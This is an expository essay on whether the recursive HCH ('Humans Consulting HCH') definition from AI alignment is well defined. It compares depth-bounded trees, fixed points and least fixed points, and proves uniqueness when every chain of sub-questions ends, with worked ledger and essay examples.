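# Depth-bounded HCH and whether the unbounded HCH tree is well defined

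## What HCH is and what its definition leaves open

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized process for answering questions. It comes from *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that Paul Christiano published on his blog on 29 January 2016 and reposted on 25 November 2018. Christiano works on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people want.

In the definition of HCH, a human, whom Christiano calls Hugh, has a question-answering machine. When Hugh asks the machine a question, it perfectly imitates how he would answer if he had access to the machine. So the reply he reads is that of a copy of himself, who could consult another copy while working on it, who could consult another, and so on. Researchers often picture a tree with Hugh at the top, a branch for each question he asks, and a copy of Hugh at the end of every branch. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the acronym,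 which is recursive, like the definition.

A definition that refers to itself can still be a good one. The equation x = x/2 + 1 has x on both sides, and its only solution is 2. But every number satisfies x = x, and no number satisfies x = x + 1. Similarly, the definition of HCH could in principle fix one answer to a question, permit several, or permit none, depending on what Hugh does with the machine.

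### What the idealization is for

Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude after thinking with far more time and help than anyone really has. In the Arbital version of the post, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" and says it does not yet have many contenders.

The need for such a specification arose from a design for AI systems. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* considers an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". Defining that agent's goal formally requires formal definitions of the operator and of reflection. HCH is a candidate definition of reflection. According to Christiano, an agent that maximized the score HCH gave to its output would be essentially the agent in that proposal.

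Christiano developed the idea before he named it HCH. In April 2012, his *A formalization of indirect normativity* tried to specify a goal precisely in terms of what a person would conclude under idealized conditions, though he said there that he did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. By December 2014 he had described the regress itself, in which Hugh rates the actions proposed by an assistant called Arthur, may consult Arthur while doing so, and also oversees the Arthur he consults. The fullest statement is in another of his blog posts, *Implementing our considered judgment*. There he imagines spending a few days on a question with all the normal tools (reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle that immediately answers any further question with his considered judgment about it. That judgment is whatever he would have written after the same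 few days, with the same oracle, had he started from that question. This is HCH under another name, with much more explicit conditions than in the 2016 post.

Nobody could run HCH as described, since it requires an unlimited supply of copies of one person. Alignment researchers care about it because of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training a model in rounds. In each round, a human answers questions with the current model's help, and a new model learns to imitate the human and model together, then replaces the old model. Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, wrote out the resulting sequence. The starting model predicts what the human says alone, and each later model predicts what the human says with the previous model's help. If every prediction were perfect, the model after n further rounds would answer as a tree of humans n levels deep would, without anyone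 having to assemble the tree. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a continuous version of this process. On 99% of occasions, the machine's reply is a single prediction. On the other 1%, Christiano also takes a training question, answers it himself with the machine's help, and adds the question and answer to the log from which the machine makes its predictions.

HCH is useful here because it separates the question of whether its answers would be good from the question of whether training gets a model close to it. Christiano also defines a realizable variant for a prediction algorithm P, which is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same variant. He warns that this is totally different from P's prediction of HCH, and that it will generally predict worse but is easier to implement. Because the variant is also defined in terms of itself, any problems that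 self-reference causes for the ideal can arise in the practical version too.

There is a large, separate dispute over whether HCH's answers would be good. Harth points out that HCH is a family of processes, one for each choice of human and working time, and that its competence depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the conjecture that people can break hard problems into pieces small enough to handle in short periods of work. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's knee-jerk reaction. But the dispute only arises if HCH has an answer to judge, and whether it does is more a question of logic and mathematics than of human ability.

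### Simplifying assumptions

Some idealizations keep the logical problem apart from the practical ones.

The machine imitates Hugh perfectly. If Hugh would give one answer to a question three times out of four and a different answer the fourth time, the machine gives those answers with those same probabilities. Prediction errors matter a great deal for a trained model, but they are a separate problem from self-reference.

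Questions and answers are text, and *Implementing our considered judgment* represents each as a computer file of at most one gigabyte. The exact limit is arbitrary, but having one makes the number of possible questions finite. There are about 2 to the power of 8 billion such files, a number with some 2.4 billion digits. A table with an answer to every question would be absurdly large but still finite, so ordinary theorems would apply to it.

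Hugh works for a limited time, say two days. Christiano describes the same two days repeating, with only the question and the machine's replies changing. Hugh can send only finitely many questions in that time, even if he writes a program to send millions, so every copy of him in the tree has finitely many branches directly below it.

Hugh's clock also stops while the machine replies, so for him the reply is immediate. Seen from outside, as Harth put it, one has to freeze time for the human until the subtree below him has finished. If the clock kept running, Hugh would reach the end of his second day and write something down whether or not a reply had come. Because the clock stops, he never reaches that deadline if the copies below him never finish, and he waits forever. The limit on each person's work therefore does not limit the work of the whole tree.

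### Kennaway's questions

In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway said it was not at all clear to him how HCH works. He first asked how the recursion bottoms out. He argued that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do so too, and if the real Hugh does not ask, the machine goes unused. He then supposed that the recursion somehow stops at level n, where Hugh answers without consulting anything. He asked how this Hugh differs from the one just above him, who did consult, and whether he knows he is the last one. He also asked what is gained over asking Hugh directly if all the others merely relay the last Hugh's answer.

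The puzzle about the last Hugh arises only if every Hugh faces the same question. Copies of one person can behave differently when given different questions, and a Hugh who splits a hard question will hand down easier ones (the commenter Vaniver answered Kennaway along these lines). For example, Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* suggests finding the best item in a collection by dividing the collection in two, asking for the best item in each half, and comparing the two winners. Suppose Hugh must pick the best of eight essays but has time to read only two properly. He splits them into two groups of four without reading them and sends each group to a copy. Those copies do the same, which makes four questions of two essays each. Each copy with two essays reads both and names the better one without asking any further questions. The winners are then passed back up, and each Hugh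 along the way reads the two he receives and picks one.

Seven Hughs take part, and none of them reads more than two essays. The Hughs at the bottom stop because of what their questions contain. They don't need to know that they are at the bottom, and if every Hugh starts from the same situation, they can't know their level unless it is written in the question.

The essay example also bears on Kennaway's doubt about what anyone gains from HCH. He allowed that Hugh could resolve to ask only questions "smaller" than his own, but thought this would give the same answer that unaided Hugh would have reached, only faster. That would be right if Hugh had unlimited time, but not if he has two days. With 1,024 essays, the same procedure uses 1,023 Hughs on ten levels, who together do a job that one Hugh could not have finished in two days.

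Kennaway's worry applies in full to a Hugh who passes the question on. Suppose Hugh receives the file of eight essays, types the whole question into the machine unchanged, and copies out the reply. His copy gets the same question in the same situation and does the same thing, as does every copy after that. Nothing in the definition ends this chain. Taking the machine away from the Hugh at level n would end it, but the machine one level up would then imitate a Hugh who has no machine, and Christiano's definition says that the Hugh it imitates has one.

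### Four checks

Kennaway was asking mainly about whether the process stops. Another commenter, cousin_it, said that the self-referring definition probably has many solutions, some of which might be weird. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition, even for a fully specified Hugh, unless the questions are well-founded, which means roughly that no chain of sub-questions goes on forever. He added that he would not count on a method finding the right solution if a bad one exists. Together, the two exchanges suggest four things to check for any particular Hugh. A policy is a complete table of answers, or of probabilities over answers. It is consistent if Hugh, consulting a machine that replies from the table, would produce the same table.

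1. Existence: is there at least one consistent policy?
2. Uniqueness: is there only one?
3. Termination: if the copies really set to work from the top down, does every one of them finish?
4. Convergence: if one cuts the tree off at depth n, so that the Hughs at the bottom have no machine, do the answers at the top settle down as n grows?

A consistent table of definite answers may not exist, because Hugh could put the yes-or-no question he was asked to the machine and write down the opposite of its reply. Christiano avoids this by letting the table hold probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees at least one consistent policy. Iterated amplification depends most directly on convergence as the tree gets deeper, since each round of training adds a level. Harth defined the ideal for a predictor as the limit of the sequence of models and noted that nobody could carry out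 the infinitely many training steps, but he gave no argument that the sequence has a limit.

The Hugh who splits the pile of essays passes every test. His verdicts on pairs do not depend on the machine, his verdicts on fours depend only on those for pairs, and his verdict on eight depends only on those for fours. A table of his answers can therefore be filled in from the bottom in only one way, and the copies finish. Finite trees reach the same answer by depth 2. At depth 0 Hugh has no machine and guesses from the two essays he has time to read. At depth 1 he has two copies, each guessing the winner among four essays. At depth 2 the tree is deep enough for the whole tournament, and adding levels changes nothing.

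A consistent policy exists for the Hugh who passes the question on, because he copies out whatever the table gives as the best essay and so agrees with it. The policy is not unique, since the table could name any of the eight essays, or give any other text, and he would still agree with it. The process never terminates, but the finite trees converge. The bottom Hugh has no machine, so he gives his unaided answer, and everyone above relays it, whatever the depth. So if HCH is defined as a consistent table, every possible reply to this Hugh's question is acceptable. If it is defined as the result of running the process, there is no reply, and if it is defined by finite trees, the reply is what Hugh would have said on his own.

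## Two ways to write the definition: finite depth and fixed point

The three definitions of HCH give different results for the Hugh who passes his question on, but they all start from the same operation, which takes a policy and returns the policy of a Hugh who consults it.

### The consult map

Suppose first that Hugh always does the same thing in the same situation. A policy p is then a lookup table with one answer, p(q), for each question q. Hugh has a machine that replies from this table, so when he types the question m, it prints p(m). We give him q and record what he has written after his two days. Doing this for every question, each time from the same starting situation, produces a second table, which holds the answers of a Hugh who consults the first. The consult map T turns the first table, p, into the second, T(p).

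The definition of T itself is not circular. The machine in the room reads from a finished table p, and no copy of Hugh answers the lookups, so each entry of T(p) takes one Hugh two days to produce. Nobody could work through all the entries, but each has a definite value. An entry of T(p) depends only on the entries of p that Hugh looks up while answering, and he may choose the second after reading the first.

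Real people vary. For a Hugh who might answer the same question differently on different occasions, p(a | m) is the probability that the machine replies a to the question m. Hugh's own behavior has probabilities too. Write H(m₁ | q) for the chance that, given q, he first asks m₁, and so on for each later step, given everything he has read up to then. The chance that he asks two questions, gets the replies a₁ and a₂ and then writes the answer a is

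H(m₁ | q) × p(a₁ | m₁) × H(m₂ | q, m₁, a₁) × p(a₂ | m₂) × H(a | q, m₁, a₁, m₂, a₂).

The probability that T(p) assigns to the answer a is the sum of such products over every sequence of questions and replies that could end with Hugh writing a. Longer sequences give products with more factors.

Each reply has its own factor because each call to the machine is an independent draw, like asking a fresh copy of Hugh. This matters when he asks the same question more than once. Suppose Hugh, working alone, judges a certain signature a forgery three times out of four. If he asks the machine three times and goes with the majority, he calls it a forgery with probability 27/32, or about 84%. If the machine drew one reply and repeated it, the probability would stay at 75%.

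### Trees of finite depth

The first definition climbs from the bottom. HCH₀ is the policy of the unaided human, who has no machine. For every n from 1 upward,

HCHₙ = T(HCHₙ₋₁),

so HCH₁ is Hugh consulting a machine that imitates unaided Hugh, HCH₂ is Hugh consulting a machine that imitates HCH₁, and so on. Christiano's Arbital version of the definition begins in much this way. It first describes a human whose machine imitates what she would do if asked a question. Then, "to make things twice as tricky", it gives a machine to the human being imitated as well. If the first imitated human works alone, the opening sentences describe HCH₁. The trailing dots after the second step turn the ladder into an endless regress.

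HCHₙ gives the same answers as a tree of people with n levels below the top, which we can prove by induction. A tree with no levels below the top is one unaided Hugh, which is HCH₀ by definition. Suppose the claim holds for trees with n−1 levels below the top. In a tree with n levels below the top, each question m that the top Hugh asks goes to a new copy with n−1 levels below him, so by assumption the copy's reply has the probabilities that HCHₙ₋₁ gives for m. Different questions go to different copies, whose subtrees share nobody, so the replies are independent draws once Hugh has chosen his questions. The top Hugh is therefore in the same position as a Hugh consulting the table HCHₙ₋₁, and his answers have the distribution T(HCHₙ₋₁), which is HCHₙ.

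The two forms need very different amounts of labor. If everybody above the bottom asks ten questions, a tree with three levels below the top needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people to answer one question. The table method goes through the whole list of questions four times, once for each depth from 0 to 3, and ends with an answer to every question on the list. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that a tree proving a theorem might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. With tables, someone works on the lemma only once at each depth, and everyone above can look it up.

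The consult map also depends on the human and his working time, which Rafael Harth, in the same comments, writes as subscripts h and t on HCH. Changing either changes every table built from the map. Harth gives a recursion over n only for the version that uses a prediction algorithm P. Stage 0 is P's learned prediction of what h says, and stage n is P's learned prediction of the output of stage n−1. Read literally, this leaves the human out after stage 0, so a perfect predictor would reproduce stage 0 at every later stage. The recursion works only if stage n predicts what the human says when consulting stage n−1, which is presumably what Harth meant. On that reading, if P is perfect, stage n is HCHₙ, and the limit Harth takes over n is the limit of the finite trees.

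### One sum at four depths

The recursion needs a base case, and until the tree is deep enough the choice of base case affects the answer. Suppose a question asks for the combined total of four long ledgers. They come to 10, 20, 70 and 40 thousand dollars, so the right answer is 140 thousand. Adding up one ledger takes Hugh nearly all of his two days, so he adds up the last ledger himself, asks the machine for the total of the others, and adds the two numbers. If a question contains only one ledger, he adds it up and answers without the machine.

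When Hugh has several ledgers and no machine, he can still add up the last one, but he must then decide what to report. A literal-minded Hugh might report only that total. Another might assume that the other ledgers are about the same size and multiply the total by the number of ledgers. The answers for the two base cases, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Depth | Unaided Hugh reports the one ledger he added up | Unaided Hugh multiplies by the number of ledgers |
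|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | 110 | 250 |
| 2 | 130 | 150 |
| 3 | 140 | 140 |

At depth 0 Hugh adds up the fourth ledger, gets 40, and guesses the total by either reporting 40 or multiplying it by four. At depth 1 he adds his 40 to the reply of an unaided copy who has the first three ledgers and adds up only the third. That copy says 70 or 210, so the top Hugh says 110 or 250. At depth 2 the unaided copy has the first two ledgers and says 20 or 40, so the Hugh above him says 90 or 110, and the top Hugh says 130 or 150. At depth 3 the bottom copy has only the first ledger, so he says 10 without guessing, and the Hughs above him say 30, 100 and 140. Any deeper tree also gives 140, because nobody asks a question below that level.

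In the right-hand column, the answer is 20 too high at depth 0 and 110 too high at depth 1. An extra level can therefore make the answer less accurate when the tree still ends in guesses, because a guess about three ledgers based on the largest one is worse than a guess about four based on a mid-sized one. In this example, the base case doesn't affect the answer from depth 3 onward, provided unaided Hugh adds up a single ledger correctly.

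The base case can be a Hugh with no machine or a Hugh whose machine gives the same reply to everything, such as "no help available". If c is the table with that reply in every entry, the second Hugh's policy is T(c), and applying T n+1 times to c gives the policy of a tree that ends this way and has n levels below the top. A Hugh who reads this reply may behave differently from one who knows he has no machine, so the finite definition must specify which one is at the bottom.

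### The fixed point

Christiano's original wording has no bottom. The machine answers each question as Hugh would with access to that very machine. If p is the machine's table, then Hugh's table is T(p), and for the machine to imitate him perfectly the two tables must be identical. So the definition becomes an equation,

HCH = T(HCH),

and any policy that solves it is a fixed point of T, a policy that the consult map returns unchanged.

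The equation is easy to solve for the ledgers. The entry for the first ledger alone must be 10, because Hugh doesn't consult the machine about it. The entry for the first two must be 20 more, for the first three 70 more than that, and for all four another 40, which gives 140. The calculation never involves Hugh working without access to the machine, so it doesn't matter how he would guess. In general, the fixed-point definition needs neither a depth nor a base case, but it may have several solutions.

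Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution once policies may hold probabilities. T(p) consists of sums and products of entries of p, and Hugh's two days limit the number of factors in each product, so T(p) changes continuously with p. The possible policies form a closed, bounded and convex set (a mixture of two policies is again a policy), and T maps this set into itself. The theorem requires only these conditions, but it doesn't determine which policy solves the equation or how many do.

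Harth's limit, where it exists, is a fixed point. If the tables HCH₀, HCH₁, HCH₂ and so on approach some table L, then the tables T(HCHₙ) approach T(L), because T is continuous. Since T(HCHₙ) is HCHₙ₊₁, these tables also approach L, and therefore T(L) = L. But a fixed point need not be the limit of finite trees that start from unaided Hugh.

Evan Hubinger uses the fixed-point definition in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Amp, the amplification operator, is the consult map with a trained model in place of a table. Iteratively training M to imitate Amp(M) "limits to the fixed point of the Amp operator", he writes, and this fixed point is HCH. He adds that HCH is in effect a massive tree of humans.

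In that description, the word "the" presupposes that Amp has only one fixed point, and "limits to" presupposes that repeated training approaches it. Calling the fixed point a tree equates the solution of an equation with the outcome of a process that might never finish. In a footnote, Hubinger says the limit requires a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. These idealizations remove prediction error, so every round of training computes T exactly, but they don't show that the rounds converge or that T has only one fixed point.

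In another footnote, Hubinger says the procedure is effectively the same if the model answers some fixed fraction of the questions in place of the human. The two versions have the same fixed points. Let c be the fraction, less than 1, that the model answers. The new operation turns p into c × p + (1−c) × T(p), so p is a fixed point exactly when p = c × p + (1−c) × T(p). Subtracting c × p from both sides and dividing by 1−c gives p = T(p).

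The answers at finite depth do change, however. For the Hugh who multiplies, starting from his unaided policy with c equal to one half, one round of T gives 250 for the four ledgers, while one round of the new operation gives 160 or 250 with equal probability. Two procedures can therefore have the same fixed points and still produce different answers after the same number of rounds.

### Starting from silence

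A third reading keeps the step-by-step construction of the finite trees but removes the guess at the bottom. It starts from a machine that never replies and applies T repeatedly. Here a table may contain "no reply" as well as answers. If Hugh sends a question whose entry is "no reply", his clock stops, he waits forever, and the entry for the question he was working on also becomes "no reply".

After one application, the table has answers to exactly those questions that Hugh settles without the machine. After two, it also has answers to the questions he settles by asking the machine only questions of that kind. In the ledger example, the table has the total of the first ledger after one application, of the first two after two, and of all four after four. The finite trees needed one application fewer because they start from unaided Hugh, who already gets the first ledger right.

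Once an answer appears, it never changes. Suppose one table contains every answer in another, and perhaps more. If Hugh finishes a question using the smaller table, then every question he sent received a reply. The larger table gives him the same replies, so he does the same things and writes the same answer. T therefore preserves containment between tables. The silent table has no answers, so the next table contains it, and applying T repeatedly keeps this true, so each later table contains the one before.

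Every application of T that changes the table answers at least one new question, so with a finite number N of questions, the table stops changing after at most N applications. A table that T leaves unchanged is a fixed point. This one is also the least fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point contains all of its answers. The silent table has no answers that a given fixed point p lacks, and applying T to both tables preserves this relation. Since T leaves p unchanged, the grown table still has no answers that p lacks after N applications. There can be only one least fixed point, because two would each contain all the answers of the other. Kleene's fixed point theorem generalizes this argument, and computer scientists use it to give meaning to programs that call themselves.

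The least fixed point gives each question the answer its tree produces, or "no reply" if the tree never finishes. When a question's tree does finish, all fixed points and all sufficiently deep finite trees give the same answer, so the readings can disagree only about questions whose trees never finish.

The argument fails if Hugh can notice that a reply is missing. Suppose his clock kept running while he waited, and someone asked him whether the machine can total the first ledger within an hour. With the silent machine, he waits an hour and writes "no". At the second application, the table has an entry for the first ledger, so the machine replies and Hugh writes "yes". This changes an earlier answer, so the tables no longer only gain entries. Stopping his clock prevents this, as long as it stays stopped until every reply he is waiting for has arrived. Otherwise, if he sent a thousand questions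 at once and read the replies as they came in, he could see which were missing and act on that.

A reply that reports failure causes no such trouble. Vaniver suggested that a Hugh could pass back a message saying that he didn't know how to make progress on his part of the problem. The copy who writes that message has finished his work, so the message is an ordinary answer that the Hugh above him can treat as he likes, whereas the least fixed point marks only cases where no message comes back.

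If Hugh's replies vary, each entry of the table holds probabilities that may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that no reply ever comes. The formula for T contains no negative terms, so raising the machine's probabilities can never lower Hugh's. If we start from zero everywhere, the probabilities therefore never fall from one application of T to the next. They can't exceed 1, so they approach a limit, which by continuity is again the least fixed point. Reaching it may take infinitely many applications. For example, if Hugh tosses a coin and either answers directly or passes his question on unchanged, the chance of a reply is 1/2 after one application, 3/4 after two and 7/8 after three, approaching 1 but never reaching it.

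The three readings compare as follows for a given human and working time.

| Reading | Does it exist? | Is it unique? | Does it answer every question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-n HCH, HCHₙ = T(HCHₙ₋₁) | Always | Yes, for a given n and a given base case | Yes, since every copy reaches his deadline and hands in whatever he has, even a blank page |
| Fixed point, HCH = T(HCH) | Always, if policies may hold probabilities; with definite answers only, sometimes not | Sometimes not | Yes, since the table has no gaps |
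| Least fixed point, built up from a machine that never replies | Always, if Hugh cannot notice a missing reply | Always | Sometimes not; a question whose tree never finishes gets no reply |

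## Checking that every chain of questions ends

The three readings of HCH can differ only on questions whose trees never finish. To rule out such questions, Hugh needs a way of working that makes every chain of questions end, and somebody needs to check that he follows it.

### Splitting questions into smaller ones

In the comments under Christiano's post, Vaniver proposed that Hugh answer the questions he can and divide those that are too complicated. He would ask the machine about each part separately and work out the overall answer from the replies. Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture that Hugh can't prove directly but could prove with lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine for each lemma. The copy who receives A decides that he needs Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and sends back the proof. The copy working on A then reads the replies, which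 may include proofs, disproofs and admissions of failure, and either writes his conclusion about A or asks about further parts of it.

Splitting alone doesn't guarantee that this strategy terminates, though Vaniver thought it looked as if it would. Mathematicians sometimes attack a conjecture by trying to prove something stronger, and a Hugh with this habit could keep asking for stronger lemmas without reaching one he can prove. Vaniver raised the case of a circle, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. To catch circles, he suggested that each Hugh pass down the stack trace, the list of questions still open above the new copy. If A is asked a second time, the copy who receives it can see it on the list and report failure.

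If Hugh never asks a question already on his list, and there are only finitely many questions, then every chain ends, because each level uses up one of them. But the list becomes part of the question, so the answer about a lemma can depend on which questions led to it. Suppose B follows from A, and A follows either from B or from a lemma D that a copy can prove unaided. A copy who receives B while A is on the list may not ask for A, so he reports failure. A copy who receives B with an empty list can ask for A, which another copy derives from D, so he proves B. The list also fails to catch a circle in which each copy rewords the question or, if there are infinitely many questions, an endless chain that never repeats.

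Kennaway's idea that Hugh ask only "smaller" questions is a more general requirement, because he meant smaller "in some well-ordered sense". In a well-ordered collection, every group of items has a smallest member. An endless chain of ever-smaller questions would have no smallest member, so every chain must end.

A question can be smaller in this sense even if its text is longer. With Vaniver's list, the text grows at every level while the number of questions not yet on the list shrinks. Hugh also doesn't need to know in advance how deep the tree will go. Suppose he must check a proof with three lemmas, each of which splits into an unknown number of cases. He asks how many cases the next lemma has, which a copy can count without help, and then hands down a question with that many cases left. Each copy below checks one case and hands down the rest. When a lemma runs out of cases, the count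 for the next one may be a million, but the chain still ends, because each question is smaller than the one above it when ranked first by lemmas left and then by cases left.

The 1,024 essays already answer Kennaway's doubt about what anyone gains this way. In the same comments, cousin_it asked about a much bigger tree, with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. It contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people, who do about three million years of work on a single question. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the Hughs could also send each other pointers (references to text that nobody has to copy out). He added that it was hard to know and that most people weren't so optimistic, and cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The quality of the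 tree's answers is therefore disputed. But one unaided Hugh would need three million years to do the same amount of work, and by then he would hardly be the person whose judgment HCH is meant to extend.

### Why there is then only one solution

Neither Vaniver nor Kennaway proved that shrinking questions give HCH a unique answer, but the proof is short. We again assume that Hugh always does the same thing in the same situation and that no chain of questions goes on forever.

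We first show that each tree is finite if every chain of questions ends. This is a case of Kőnig's lemma, which Dénes Kőnig published in 1927. Suppose the tree below some question were infinite. Hugh sends only finitely many questions, so at least one of them must have an infinite tree below it. The same argument applies to the copy who receives that question, and so on. Following these questions down gives a chain that never ends, which contradicts the assumption that every chain ends.

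The proof needs both Hugh's deadline and the absence of endless chains, since a Hugh who could send infinitely many questions would have an infinite tree at depth 1. Software can have a similar problem. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested recursive language models, which write code to examine a long prompt in pieces and call a language model on those pieces. Allowing one level of calls raised the score of the model DeepSeek v3.2 from 0.0% to 42.1% on a benchmark called OOLONG. With two levels, models began to "spawn endless sub-calls". A limit of two levels rules out long chains, so the problem must have been that individual callers kept making more calls. On a simpler test, more recursion lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised its time per answer from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds, though each condition had only 20 samples and a single run.

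Since each tree is finite, every question has a rank. A question has rank 0 if Hugh answers it without the machine. Otherwise,

rank(q) = 1 + the highest rank among the questions that Hugh sends while answering q.

A question's rank is the number of levels below the top of its tree. The rank is 3 for the total of four ledgers and 2 for the best of eight essays.

The least fixed point G is built by starting with a machine that never replies and repeatedly applying the consult map T. A question of rank r has an answer after r+1 applications. For rank 0, Hugh doesn't consult the machine, so one application is enough. For a higher rank, he sends only questions of lower rank, whose answers are already in the table, so he finishes. Since every question has a rank, G answers every question.

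Let p be any fixed point of T. It must agree with G on questions of rank 0, because Hugh writes the same answer to those whatever the table contains. Suppose that p and G agree on all questions below rank r, and that Hugh gets a question q of rank r. He chooses his first sub-question before he has read any reply, so it is the same with either table. Its rank is below r, so he gets the same reply from both tables. He then sends the same second sub-question, again gets the same reply, and so on until he writes the same answer. So T(p) and T(G) have the same entry for q. Since p and G are both fixed points of T, they agree on q as well. By induction on rank, they agree on every question, so G is the only fixed point.

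*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) asserts this result for training without proof. It says the limit of amplification "should only have one fixed point" if the humans are careful enough to avoid loops and infinite deferrals, so that every sub-question is a strict reduction of the original. It adds that several fixed points might be possible in practice, because training only goes to finite depth and humans may not always manage strict reductions.

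The second reason is sound, since the proof fails if a single chain never ends. Finite depth by itself is harmless if imitation is perfect. Suppose an early model guesses that n rounds of training will produce p, and n rounds starting from p do produce p. Then repeating those n rounds any number of times still produces p. But by the same induction, applying T more than rank(q) times gives q its answer in G, whatever the starting table. So with strict reductions, p must be G.

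If the human behaves randomly, an endless tree may be possible but have probability zero, as with the Hugh who tosses a coin to decide whether to pass his question on. His least fixed point gives probabilities that add up to 1 for each question. Any fixed point must give each answer at least as much probability as the least one does, and the total cannot exceed 1, so again there is only one solution.

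### How deep the tree must be

Finite trees reach this solution as soon as they are deep enough for the question:

HCHₙ(q) = G(q) whenever n ≥ rank(q).

The proof is again by induction on rank. On a question of rank 0, Hugh doesn't use the machine, and we assume that he writes the same answer when he has no machine. (If taking it away would change his answer, the trees need one more level.) A question of higher rank, up to n, has sub-questions of rank at most n−1. The copies who receive them have n−1 levels below them, so by induction their replies match G, and the top Hugh asks and writes what he would with G. This is why the total for the four ledgers was 140 thousand at depth 3 and didn't change at greater depths. The coin-tossing Hugh's question has no rank, so the proof doesn't cover it. In a tree with n levels below the top, the unaided Hugh at the bottom still supplies the answer with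 probability 1/2ⁿ.

There may be no single depth that is enough for every question. The total of k ledgers has rank k−1, so if questions can have any length, then for every depth n some ledger question needs a greater depth. With a finite list of N questions, the highest rank is at most N−1, because a question can't appear below itself in a finite tree. If it did, the copy who received it would do what the Hugh above him did, so the question would appear again below that copy, and so on without end. This bound is far too large to be useful for Christiano's one-gigabyte files.

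Someone who sees only the answer at depth n can't tell whether n was enough. Conor McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* treats a recursive program as a tree of requests and responses, the same shape as HCH, and runs it on a limited supply of "petrol". Each unit expands the calls by one more layer, and a calculation that runs out of petrol returns a failure instead of a guess. More petrol can turn a failure into an answer but never changes an answer. Depth-n HCH lacks this property because the Hugh at the bottom guesses, as he did with the ledgers. To get McBride's guarantee, the Hughs at the bottom would have to write "out of depth" whenever they wanted to ask the machine a question, and every Hugh who received that reply would have to pass it up unchanged.

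### Replies that lead Hugh upward

The uniqueness proof follows Hugh through the questions he sends when the replies come from G. Some Hughs send only smaller questions whatever the machine replies. The one with the ledgers always asks about the ledgers before the last, and he can decide to do this before he reads any replies. In *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator*, Arthur Charguéraud gives the corresponding condition for recursive functions and credits it to Harrison. For HCH, the condition is that Hugh writes the same answer to q with any two tables that agree on every question smaller than q, however wrong their answers may be. If this holds for every q and no chain of smaller and smaller questions is endless, there is exactly one fixed point.

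Other Hughs ask smaller questions only if the replies they get are correct. Charguéraud's example is a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x) = f(f(x−1)) for larger x. A Hugh who computes it asks about x−1 and then about whatever number he gets back. The correct reply is always 0, so both of his questions are smaller than x and his tree finishes. But if he is working on 5 and a faulty table gives 50 as the answer for 4, his next question is about 50, and Harrison's condition fails. Charguéraud describes a remedy by Krstić and Matthews, which is to find a property of every correct reply (here, being zero), show that a reply has it whenever the replies to smaller questions do, and then check that the questions shrink whenever the replies have it.

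The same thing can happen with ordinary research. Suppose Hugh must find out where a statistic came from, and his question includes an archive of reports. Each report cites an earlier one for the statistic, back to the report that describes the original survey. Reading a report takes most of his two days, so he asks the machine which report the current one cites, and then asks where the statistic in that report came from. If all the replies are right, each step moves to an earlier report and the chain ends. But if a copy misreads a footnote and names a later report, that report's citations may lead back to where Hugh started, and the chain then repeats forever.

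Perfect imitation doesn't remove this danger, since the machine copies Hugh's mistakes too. To prove that the tree finishes, we would have to know that the reports cite earlier ones and that Hugh reads the footnotes correctly. It is easier to have Hugh check the date of any report the machine names, and report failure unless it is earlier than the date of the report he was asked about. Each question he asks is then about an earlier report than the one he was given, whatever the machine replies. A wrong reply can still lead him to a wrong answer, but it can't make the tree endless. The check matters even more for a trained model, because nobody can list its errors in advance.

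### One fixed point without an end

A unique fixed point doesn't guarantee that the trees finish. Suppose that Hugh types his own question into the machine, waits for the reply, ignores it, and writes "0". For any table p, every entry of T(p) is "0", so the all-zeros table is the only fixed point. But each copy of Hugh also waits for the copy below him, so the tree never finishes and the least fixed point is "no reply" throughout. Finite trees give "0" from depth 1 onward.

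Charguéraud has an arithmetical version, f(x) = f(x) − f(x), whose only solution is zero everywhere, although a computer running it would never stop. He calls termination "sufficient, but not necessary" for a unique solution. Another of his examples translates into two questions, and Hugh answers each by asking both and adding the replies. If the answers are a and b, the equations are a = a + b and b = a + b. The first gives b = 0 and the second then gives a = 0, so there is one solution. However, the finite trees don't approach this solution as they get deeper. If unaided Hugh answers 1 to both questions, the answers are 2 at depth 1, 4 at depth 2 and 8 at depth 3, and they keep doubling.

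A proof that every chain of questions ends is stronger than a proof that the equation has exactly one solution, because it also gives a way to compute the answer. Charguéraud notes that the fixed point of a recursive definition can be a function that no program computes, even when every step of the definition is computable.

### Drawing the graph

For a small set of questions, you can check the chains on paper by drawing a dot for each question and an arrow from it to every question that Hugh might send while answering it. In round 1, you cross out the dots with no outgoing arrows, which are the questions of rank 0. In each later round, you cross out the dots whose arrows all lead to dots already crossed out in earlier rounds. If you eventually cross out every dot, no chain is endless, and a question crossed out in round n has rank at most n − 1.

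If some dots remain, each has an arrow to another remaining dot or to itself. Since there are finitely many dots, following these arrows must lead back to a dot already visited, so the remaining dots contain a cycle. In Vaniver's example, several copies may need the same lemma, which puts several arrows into one dot but makes no cycle. There is a cycle if the copy working on Aa would ask for the original conjecture.

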